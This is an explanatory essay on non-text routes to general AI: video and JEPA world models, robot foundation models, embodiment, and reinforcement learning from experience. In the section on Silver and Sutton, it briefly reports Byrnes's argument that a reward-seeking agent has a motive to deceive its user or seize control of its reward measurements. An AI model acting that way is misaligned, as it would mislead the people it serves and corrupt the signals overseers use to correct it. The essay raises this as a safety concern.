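A video model could make realistic videos of falling objects by learning how gravity works or by copying the most similar clips it has seen. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested which of these happens in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024). They trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding according to known laws, so they could compare the speeds in the generated videos with the correct ones.

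The models were almost perfect when speeds and sizes were within the range of the training data. They also learned to handle familiar objects in new combinations. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67 to 10 percent. But when objects were faster or larger than any in training, the models made large errors, and more data and larger networks did not fix them.

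Kang and colleagues also found signs that the models copied training examples instead of learning the law of motion. They trained a model only on slow and fast balls, then showed it the start of a video of a medium-speed ball. In the model's continuation, the ball's speed moved toward one of the two training speeds. When no training example fully matched a new object, the models gave priority to color, then size, speed and shape, even though color doesn't affect motion. As a result, an object might keep its color but turn into something else.

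These networks were far smaller than Veo and learned only from cartoons of simple shapes. Web video covers so much that most everyday requests are new combinations of familiar things, and the networks did get better at new combinations with more data. Their failure outside the training range matters more for science, which often aims to predict what nobody has recorded. Outsiders can't repeat the test on commercial models because they don't know what was in the training data.

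Benchmarks can only score the videos a model generates. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives a video one point for each of five rules it follows, such as that solid objects don't pass through each other and that liquids flow naturally. A model that copied its training videos well could get full marks without having learned those rules.

A test borrowed from research on infants is better suited to JEPAs. Researchers show the model two nearly identical videos, one of which contains something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. If the model has learned that objects persist, its prediction error should be larger for the impossible video. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that an earlier V-JEPA model got 98 percent of the pairs right on one test, while models that predicted pixels and language models that could process video scored closer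 to chance. Later that year, another group at Meta released a harder version with more complex scenes. Most models of all kinds scored at about chance on it, while people were almost always right.

### The theory and the failures of 2026

In May 2026, LeCun and several co-authors published two papers on JEPAs, one about what the method can guarantee and the other about how easily current models fail.

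*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a version that has no separate predictor. It trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two views of the same scene, such as successive frames, while keeping the vectors as a whole in a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. The paper assumes that a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, determine everything in a picture. It proves that if these variables are independent, follow a bell curve and drift at random, the best possible encoder recovers them exactly, except for a rotation.

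The main idea of the proof is that distorting a variable makes it harder to predict. Let ρ be the correlation between a hidden variable in one view and the same variable in the next. A feature that is proportional to the variable also has correlation ρ. The part of a feature that depends on the variable's square has correlation ρ², and the part that depends on its cube has correlation ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, the three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so an encoder gets the best score by representing the variable without distortion. A planner that measures straight-line distances can then plan as well with the encoder's vectors as with the true variables.

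The second half of the theorem limits the guarantee, among worlds of this general type, to those with bell-shaped variables. Klindt and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint positions at random from a bell curve, the encoder's vectors predicted the joint angles with an *R²* of 0.95. With recordings of the arm moving toward goals, the *R²* never exceeded 0.5. Similarly, the transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes learned a much better map from random wandering than from efficient trips. Models trained on internet video may have the same problem, since most of it shows people doing things on purpose.

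Later papers extend the theory. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) covers hidden variables with other shapes, such as points on a sphere. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) warns that a JEPA can predict accurately by relying on correlations without identifying the causes, and gives conditions under which it identifies the causes too.

The second May paper, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), tested several world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small pusher must move a T-shaped block into place. Under conditions like those in training, a JEPA called LeWorldModel succeeded 94 percent of the time. In harder runs, Maes and colleagues changed one visible feature of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates for two JEPAs, LeWorldModel and PLDM, and for DINO-WM, which uses an existing image encoder.

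| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Color of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Color of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Most of the plans failed when the background color changed, although the color has no effect on how a block moves. Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed, even though the method trains models by reducing it. On another task, moving a cube, a program that only imitated expert recordings succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for LeWorldModel and 62 percent for PLDM.

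Each of these models learned from a narrow set of simulated recordings, so the results don't show that a model trained on a million hours of varied video would fail because of a new color. Maes and colleagues think better generalization may require both larger models and new designs.

Other researchers had partial solutions by the end of the year. *AdaJEPA* (2026) keeps adjusting the model while it acts, which nearly doubled its success with unfamiliar shapes. *LeMémoire* (2026) stores every action and its result in a memory that the predictor can use. This raised success on Push-T from 50 to 72 percent when hidden properties such as friction were outside the range seen in training.

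Irrelevant movement is a harder problem, because a JEPA keeps whatever it can predict. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) found that several existing models planned poorly when other moving objects were in view, even after training on scenes that contained them. Its own model did better because it used a description of the task to select what to represent. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates what the agent can control from what it can't, and was the only model in its tests that did not collapse when the scene contained distractions. But it assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part, which would not be true of a robot working next to a person.

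### AMI Labs and other companies

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that develops JEPA-style world models. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. Tech Times reported that in June it had about a dozen staff and no product. In September Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, who worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase," according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

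Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes don't know the companies' plans, and suggests that the companies fear being copied. The secrecy makes the route hard to judge. Investors may have seen better results than the public has, or they may be betting on LeCun's reputation. The academic papers describe small models, and outsiders can't tell whether AMI Labs has trained anything much larger.

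Larger companies are also working on world models. Olson (2026) notes in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released one within two weeks in April. Most companies want them for robots, cars, games and films, where a good simulator is valuable even if it never leads to general intelligence.

### Video as a rival route

One clear advantage of video is its supply. At the rate LeCun gives for YouTube, people upload more video in a day and a half than V-JEPA 2 had in its whole training set. Video models can also beat much larger systems built on language models at short-term physical prediction. In one test, a model is given video of someone cooking and must predict what the person will do one second later. V-JEPA 2 had the right action among its top five predictions 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the different actions, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous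 best system, which used a language model and was eight times as large.

Planning with a learned model can also produce superhuman results without language. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that outperformed people at several games without being told the rules. It learned to predict only what it needed for planning, such as which side was likely to win. But a board game has a small set of legal moves and a clear winner, and MuZero could play itself millions of times. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a company or treating a patient.

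Training on more video has brought limited gains so far. When Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one percentage point. Making the network more than three times as large added another 1.5 points. The scores were already above 80 percent, which left little room to improve, and the tests did not measure planning. Still, no published results for video models resemble the steady growth in general ability that persuaded companies to spend billions on language models.

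Video-trained systems trail language models most in abstract reasoning. Their most impressive achievements are moving cups, finding diamonds in a game and solving small mazes, while language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Lower investment may explain part of the gap. V-JEPA 2's encoder has about a billion parameters, and nobody has published results from a JEPA trained with close to the computing power used for a leading language model. But size alone would not give a video model the knowledge of law or chemistry that is missing from video.

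LeCun does not explain in his 2022 design where such knowledge would come from. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the design for having no lasting store of facts. Facts are either compressed into the world model's parameters or held in a short-term memory that the system later clears. This does not necessarily make the design unworkable, since language models also keep most of their knowledge in their parameters, but they acquired that knowledge by reading. Assran and colleagues had to connect V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model for the system to answer questions about videos.

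To do most human cognitive work, a video-trained system would also have to learn to read. It might learn much as children do, by connecting words to a world it already understood, and might then need far less text than today's models. That would refute the claim that general ability has to come mainly from text. But no one has shown a JEPA learning law or chemistry this way. If developers instead attach a language model to supply the knowledge, the system may be very useful, but most of its general intelligence will still have come from text.

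## Robots and whether intelligence needs a body

By the time children learn to read, they have spent years dropping cups, pulling at tablecloths and seeing what happens. Some researchers think machines lack this kind of experience, and that no amount of text or video will make a system generally intelligent unless it also has a body.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees behave in complex ways without human language, and human abilities evolved from abilities like theirs. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may turn it into real general intelligence.

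Another reason is that acting can reveal causes that watching cannot. Suppose a system watches a room in which a lamp and a fan are always both on or both off, each half of the time. Perhaps the lamp's switch also runs the fan, or perhaps somebody always turns on both. In either case,

*P(fan on | lamp on) = 1*.

The two explanations differ only in what happens when the system turns on the lamp itself, written *do*(lamp on). The probability that the fan is then on, *P(fan on | do(lamp on))*, is 1 if the switch runs the fan and 0.5 if somebody else controls it. The system could not learn which explanation is true by watching, however long it watched, but it could find out by trying the switch a few times.

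Acting also affects how animals learn to see. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day on a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to avoid a drop and to put out their paws as a surface came closer, but the carried ones did not. The carried kittens recovered within days once they could move freely.

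In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers build knowledge in the wrong order. Animals learn about the world by acting in it, and humans then attach language to what they know. Robot developers often start with a language model and add sight and movement later. Pezzulo and colleagues also describe brain cells that rats use to track their location. When rats had to release a lever as a changing tone reached a certain pitch, some of these cells responded to particular pitches, as they would to places along a path. If abstract thought reuses circuits that evolved for movement, a system that has never moved may lack something that abstract thought depends on.

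In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that adding pictures and movements to a language model would not solve the problem. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing a game of Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. Spiegel objects that developers usually train a separate part of a multimodal model for each kind of data and then join the parts, which severs connections that an agent with a body would learn together. He proposes using one system to perceive text, images and video, and another to write, handle objects and move around.

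### What kind of acting the argument needs

Animals are weaker evidence that intelligence needs a body than they seem to be. They all belong to one evolutionary tree, so they are closer to a single case than to millions of independent ones. They also needed bodies to eat and reproduce, so evolution could not have produced a thinker without a body even if one were possible. Their history shows how intelligence arose once, but not which of the features that came with it were necessary.

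Machines also don't have to acquire abilities in the order that animals did. Language models learned to prove theorems before any robot could reliably make a bed. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that picking up objects is hard for AI while chess and calculus are often easier.

People who have hardly ever been able to move are a more direct test. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, in severe cases from the first months of life. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues found that children and adolescents with the disease, some of whom had never walked, had normal intelligence. But they could still look around, ask other people to do things and see the results, so the finding does not show that intelligence can develop without any influence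 over the world.

The lamp example requires only that a system choose an action, observe what it changes and learn from the result, which it can do without muscles. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its surroundings, although they also expect it to have a body with physical constraints and an identity that persists over time. A language model that learns programming by trial and reward fits much of this description. It can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the crash goes away, which is as much an experiment as flipping the switch. Ma and Narayanan similarly think a digital environment is enough for grounding.

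A system can also learn from other people's experiments. A clinical trial report describes what happened when doctors gave a drug to a random half of the patients, so a reader can learn what the drug causes without treating anyone. A system is still better off acting for itself when nobody has done the right experiment. It also can't learn how a wet plate slips by programming.

Spiegel's definition of AGI requires it to be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, so it would need some way to control a body. If AGI only has to do people's cognitive work, it must be able to work out why the car won't start, but someone else can loosen the bolts. Even a system that has to control a body may not need one to become intelligent, and most robot developers are betting that it doesn't.

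### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a single network meant to control many kinds of robot in many tasks. Most are vision-language-action models. One example is π0.7, from Physical Intelligence, an American company that Levine co-founded. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines Google's Gemma 3 language model, in a version with 4 billion parameters, with an "action expert" of 860 million. Models of this kind repeat a short cycle:

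1. A vision encoder turns the latest camera images into vectors, which go into the language model together with an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen."
2. The language model may write down a smaller step, such as "pick up the dish."
3. The action expert uses the language model's internal vectors to produce a chunk, a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

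The action expert generates a whole chunk of movements at once by removing noise, the way video generators produce pictures. A chunk of 50 movements for a seven-joint arm contains 350 numbers, and writing them one token at a time would be slower and less precise.

Levine told Patel that recent AI mainly gives robots prior knowledge. A language model that can process images recognizes objects and can guess what will happen to a robot that walks past a "slippery floor" sign, even though the robot has never fallen there. Recordings of robots teach the model how to move.

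Physical Intelligence's models can also combine behaviors in ways nobody planned. Levine described a robot that took two T-shirts out of a bin by mistake and, when the second got in the way, threw it back. It did the same whenever someone dropped another item on the table. According to Patel, the model had only about a second of memory at the time.

People can also use language to correct the robot. BusinessGhana reports that in an early experiment with an air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5 percent of the time, then 95 percent after a researcher spent about half an hour improving the explanation of the task. The network already had the necessary skills but couldn't use them reliably until the task was worded well.

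### Robots that start from video prediction

Chen (2025), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, argued that words cannot express enough about movement. Multimodal language models often failed even to estimate distances, so Chen proposed video as the foundation for robot control instead. World-action models take this approach. They start from a network that predicts video, and then learn to predict the robot's movements as well. The difference between the two designs is in what they predict:

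- vision-language-action model: *P(movements | images, instruction)*
- world-action model: *P(next frames, movements | images, instruction)*

A world-action model can therefore learn from recordings that show what happened but contain no movement data. Training also penalizes it for wrong predictions about the scene, which might help with motions that no robot has demonstrated.

In February 2026, NVIDIA introduced DreamZero, a world-action model built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA reported that in tests on real robots, DreamZero generalized to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as the best vision-language-action models. But generating video is slow, so NVIDIA had to optimize the system heavily before it could control a robot at seven updates a second.

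### Chores in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the California company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Their control model, Helix 2.5, had not trained on any data from those homes. It succeeded in 237 of 420 blind-judged trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

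According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot got credit for tidying a room only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys. If a person had to step in for safety even once, the trial counted as a failure.

Before learning the three chores, Helix 2.5 learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human activity. A model with the same design and training on the chores, but without Index, succeeded only 9 percent of the time. Fox (2026) reports 8 percent in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. No chore in the test made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so most of the benefit probably came from other activities.

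Figure had already trained both models on these chores in other places, so the test measured whether the robot can do a familiar task in a new home, not whether it can do a new task. The model clearly generalizes across homes, although the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the field say it doesn't generalize at all. How well it would handle an unfamiliar chore is an open question.

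A success rate of 56 percent is also far below what a household needs. If the outcome of each chore were independent, a robot would complete three in a row about 18 percent of the time (0.56³ ≈ 0.18). In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) sees a substantial gap between Figure's demonstrations and dependable housework.

Figure then trained four models on different amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each time the data doubled, the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell by a predictable amount. Companies decided to build larger language models because they saw similar patterns. But Figure varied only the amount of data, and prediction error may be a poor guide to whether a robot succeeds at its task, as Maes and colleagues found with world models in simulation.

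Generalist, another American company, found that model size matters too. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that models with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. According to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, the company had more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026, and its GEN-1 model averaged 99 percent success on several simple tasks, up from 64 percent for its predecessor.

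In August Generalist released GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its parameters. In another test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist says a short demonstration mostly brings out an ability the model almost had already.

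Physical Intelligence has worked on robots that can operate in unfamiliar surroundings since at least April 2025, when it reported that π0.5 could generalize to entirely new homes but was "far from perfect." A year later, the company's *π0.7* (2026) described a robot that folded laundry although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. Customers still need to adapt the models, and *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, describes a service that lets them upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application.

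Chinese companies face the same problem. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August that weak generalization was the biggest bottleneck for AI in robots (文汇报, *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？*, 2026).

### Language models as robot controllers

By November 2026 the two highest-ranked robot controllers in one index were general language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every model designed for robots. The index rates controllers so that the odds of one outscoring another on the same benchmark are

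*odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)*.

GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points ahead of π0, the best controller in October 2024, which gives odds of about 100 to 1.

These models control a robot by writing code. A program might request a camera image, move the gripper to a point and check whether the gripper is holding anything. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding ability and robot control. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher on robot control than its coding scores predicted. Playground suspects that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though its public results cannot confirm this. Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fits the older pattern. It was much better at coding than Gemini 4 Argon, but its robot rating was only 70 points higher.

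On the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots, the top language model completes one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. Those figures appear to include failed attempts, so a single attempt takes roughly 3 minutes and costs roughly $12. That might be acceptable for a rare repair, but not for a routine chore like putting away a cup.

Playground's ranking is evidence against Spiegel's prediction that multimodal models will fail at planning movements, although success on one task in ten hardly refutes it. The ranking is stronger evidence against the idea that robots will provide a separate path to AGI, because systems from the text route may be the best robot controllers.

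### The 100,000-year gap and the sense of touch

The usual explanation for robots' slow progress is a lack of data. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a 100,000-year data gap, based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. That is 876 million hours, counting day and night, and GEN-1's 500,000 hours of training data are less than 0.06 percent of it.

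Recording people is much faster than recording robots. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Index and together add about 35 minutes of activity every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Index would need 48 years to close Goldberg's gap, or about five years if Figure recorded ten times as much.

These calculations treat an hour of movement as equal to an hour of reading, but nobody knows how the two compare. Levine thinks robots may well need as much experience as language models. He thinks it is more useful to ask how much data a robot needs before it can do paid work, because it can then collect more data on the job.

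There is good evidence that robots can learn from recordings of people. The clearest evidence is Helix 2.5's improvement from 9 to 56 percent. Figure's *Project Go-Big* had earlier reported that robots could navigate cluttered spaces after training only on first-person human video. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence said this kind of transfer emerges as robot models scale up.

Levine expects robots to get more from video than a model that only watches does, because a robot has a purpose. Someone who watches sports for a year and only then learns that they have to play tennis will have paid attention to the wrong things. This is a more modest case for embodiment, in which a body makes learning more efficient but isn't necessary for intelligence.

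Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that dexterity depends most on touch, which video leaves out. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. When researchers numbed a person's fingertips, lighting a match took about four times as long, although the person could still see the match. Engineers had good ways to record sound and images long before neural networks learned from them, but they have nothing comparable for touch.

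Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot controller that receives signals from fingertip sensors, and Fox reports that the sensors on the company's current robot detect forces as small as three grams. But ordinary video of a person folding a towel does not record how hard the fingers press. Physical Intelligence's robots can fold laundry with simple two-fingered grippers, so Brooks's argument may apply more to matches, buttons and zippers than to most housework. His argument is also about hands, since the person with numb fingertips became clumsier but not less intelligent.

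Robots can practice in simulation without anyone having to record people. Figure trained Helix 02's low-level movement controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. At normal speed, 200,000 environments would produce 876 million hours of experience in six months. Simulation works well for walking and balance because engineers know the relevant physics and can vary it to prepare the robot for the real world. Cloth, food and the friction between a finger and a match are much harder to simulate accurately.

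Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can collect data while they work, as Waymo's driverless cars do. This has begun on a small scale. According to Physical Intelligence, a business using the company's models said in February 2026 that each new version had worked better, which meant less fatigue for its "remote intervention team." People were therefore still helping the robots from a distance, but later models could also learn from each correction.

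### Levine's timetable

Patel pressed Levine for the year when a robot could run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine's median estimate was five years, or about 2030, and he hoped robots would be doing some useful work within one or two. He expected their responsibilities to grow gradually, as those of coding assistants did when they went from completing single functions to writing much larger pieces of software.

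Levine said the forecast depended on some luck and on developers being able to combine existing ideas in the right way, without needing a profoundly new one. Levine declined to estimate how much of all physical labor robots would do by then. As the co-founder of a robotics company, Levine also has reason to be optimistic.

The early part of the timetable has held up, since robots are doing useful work for customers, though with human help. The prediction about a robot housekeeper is much harder to judge. Levine described a robot that would follow one set of instructions for six months or a year, cooking, shopping and doing laundry, while Figure tested three separate chores.

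Physical Intelligence builds its robot models on a language model, so even if Levine is right about 2030, a robot housekeeper built this way would still depend on training on text.

### Removing the language model

People can lose language and keep much of their intelligence. A stroke sometimes destroys nearly all of a person's ability to speak and understand speech. In a 2016 review, Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley found that people with such damage could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and find their way around. They had learned many of these skills with the help of language but no longer needed language to use them.

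Most robot systems would stop working after a similar loss. The table shows what would probably remain if developers removed everything that came from a language model.

| System | Role of the language model | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra controlling a robot | It is the whole controller | Nothing |
| π0.7 | It supplies 4 billion of about 4.9 billion parameters | An action expert without the inputs it needs |
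| DreamZero | A text encoder passes on the instruction | Video and movement prediction, but no way to receive a request in words |
| V-JEPA 2 robot planner | None | Moving objects to match a photograph |
| Helix 2.5 | None in pretraining | Probably the three household chores |

Helix 2.5 is the most important case because Figure trained it from random values on Index alone, whereas its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model. A robot can therefore learn to make beds in unfamiliar homes without getting its knowledge from a language model. The experiment does not show that a language model would have been useless, because the version that succeeded 9 percent of the time also started from random values. Figure reported that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate to Helix 02 with half as much task data, but the two had trained on different kinds of data in different places.

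The systems in the table that could work without a language model can do only a few things. Those that can also discuss contract law or diagnose a boiler would lose nearly all their abilities without one. This fits the view that broad ability comes from text, but it may partly reflect convenience. Pezzulo and colleagues note that developers build on language models because no other kind of data is available on the same scale as text. Index is an attempt to change that.

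A fairer test would train two copies of the same robot on the same recordings of human activity, one starting from a language model and the other from random values. Both would then learn to follow spoken instructions. Asking each to prepare a room for a guest who uses a wheelchair would reveal more about the difference between them than asking it to fold towels, because the robot would have to work out which furniture is in the way and what the guest needs to reach.

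## Learning from experience instead of human text

Text, most video and Figure's recordings of household chores show a model what people do. A system that learns purely from experience needs no such examples, because it relies on reinforcement learning alone. Some of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning think it can produce superintelligence without human text.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

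Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability *p(a)* for each legal move *a*, along with a value *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. The network starts with random parameters, and training repeats a loop:

1. AlphaZero plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, following about 800 lines of play. Along each line, it picks the move with the highest *Q(a) + c·p(a)·√N/(1 + n(a))*. Here *Q(a)* is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, *n(a)* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore favors moves that have worked well and promising moves that it has hardly explored.
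2. The share of the search that went to each move, *π(a)*, guides the choice of move. These shares are usually better than the network's first guess because the search has looked at the consequences.
3. The game ends with a result, *z*, of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce *(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)*, so that it predicts results better and guesses moves more like those the search preferred.
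5. The better network makes the next search better, and the loop starts again.

The second part of that penalty has the same form as a language model's penalty for failing to predict a token. But AlphaZero learns to match the results of its own search rather than human writing, and those results improve as AlphaZero does.

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, over 44 million games, using thousands of Google's AI chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. Human examples might even have held AlphaZero back. DeepMind had trained a network on experts' games while working on AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program with a similar network that learned only Go. The network trained on experts' games was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within a day.

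### Why games are a special case

Like MuZero, AlphaZero benefits from playing games that have a clear winner and can be repeated quickly. The 44 million games of chess it played in training would take about 5,000 years at an hour each. AlphaZero also has the rules, so it can search ahead knowing exactly which position follows each move.

Another advantage of Go is that one player wins even if both move at random, so a program can start learning from its first game. A program that writes random symbols will almost never produce a valid proof, so it never gets a reward to learn from.

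The video game StarCraft II was too complex for DeepMind's AlphaStar to learn through self-play alone. According to the forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), AlphaStar first had to imitate human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. The essay generously assumes that a professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, about 23 years in total, and AlphaStar still needed more than 2,500 times as much practice.

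This is a problem of sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. The comparison is a little unfair because people come to StarCraft already knowing what an army is and why it needs supplies. Their head start also suggests that general knowledge makes learning much faster, and a language model has plenty of it.

### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Language models could handle a much wider range of tasks, so most of the field switched to them. Silver and Sutton think the field lost the ability to discover new knowledge when it switched, and that AI can now have both that ability and the breadth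 of language models.

David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. The agents' rewards would come from measurable results. Today, an expert often judges a model's advice before anyone has tried it, so the model can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity. If the user asked to get fitter, a second neural network would combine these measurements into a reward, and change how it weighs them if the user was unhappy with the results.

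Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They point out that an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and that only testing ideas against the world could have corrected this error.

A reward measured in the real world can still be a poor training signal. Heart rate, for example, changes slowly and for many reasons, so one user's data provides little evidence about which advice worked. Byrnes, who also expects future AI to rely on reinforcement learning, argued in a reply to Silver and Sutton that their plan has an unsolved safety problem. An agent that cares only about its reward has a motive to deceive its user or take control of the measurements.

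Their main example also shows how much human data can help. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton made a more basic objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. Language models learn what a person would say in a situation, but Sutton thinks an intelligent system has to learn what will happen if it acts. He thinks it also needs a goal, because without one no action is better than another. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, since it changes nothing in the world.

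This describes pretraining well, but it fits reinforcement learning on code less well, because there the model has the goal of passing the tests. When Patel raised a similar point about mathematics, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

Sutton looks to animals for a better model of learning. Squirrels learn about their world without formal teaching, and he thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel answers with the example of seal hunting in the Arctic. No one could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agrees, but calls such copying a small addition to trial and error. It may be small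 in evolutionary terms, but AGI has to do people's cognitive work, and most of that depends on knowledge from earlier generations.

Patel also asked how an agent could learn from a reward that arrives only after ten years, as when a founder sells a company. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, one of the methods he developed. The agent keeps an estimate, *V(s)*, of the reward it can expect from situation *s*. After each step, it updates the estimate:

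*V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]*,

where *r* is any immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards and *α* sets the speed of learning. If signing a customer raises the founder's estimated chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, that increase acts as a reward straight away. The method works only if the estimates are reasonably good, however, and an agent that has never seen a company succeed has little basis for them. A language model has at least read about thousands of companies.

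### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton each now have a company. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Fortune (2026) described him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who had argued that no other method could create AI that surpasses human knowledge.

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce the venture firm Sequoia's investment in Ineffable Intelligence. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that learns without pretraining or imitating anyone. By acting in "a world built to teach it," the system might rediscover language, mathematics and science, then go beyond them.

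Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Its public record so far includes no research results. Three of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, so they know how hard it can be to start without human examples.

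Rediscovering language may be more plausible than it sounds. In the 1980s, deaf children at new schools in Nicaragua, most of whom had grown up without any full language, created a sign language of their own. But the children had one another and a good deal to talk about. A superlearner would also eventually have to read what people have written, because no one can derive the tax code or the name of a drug from first principles.

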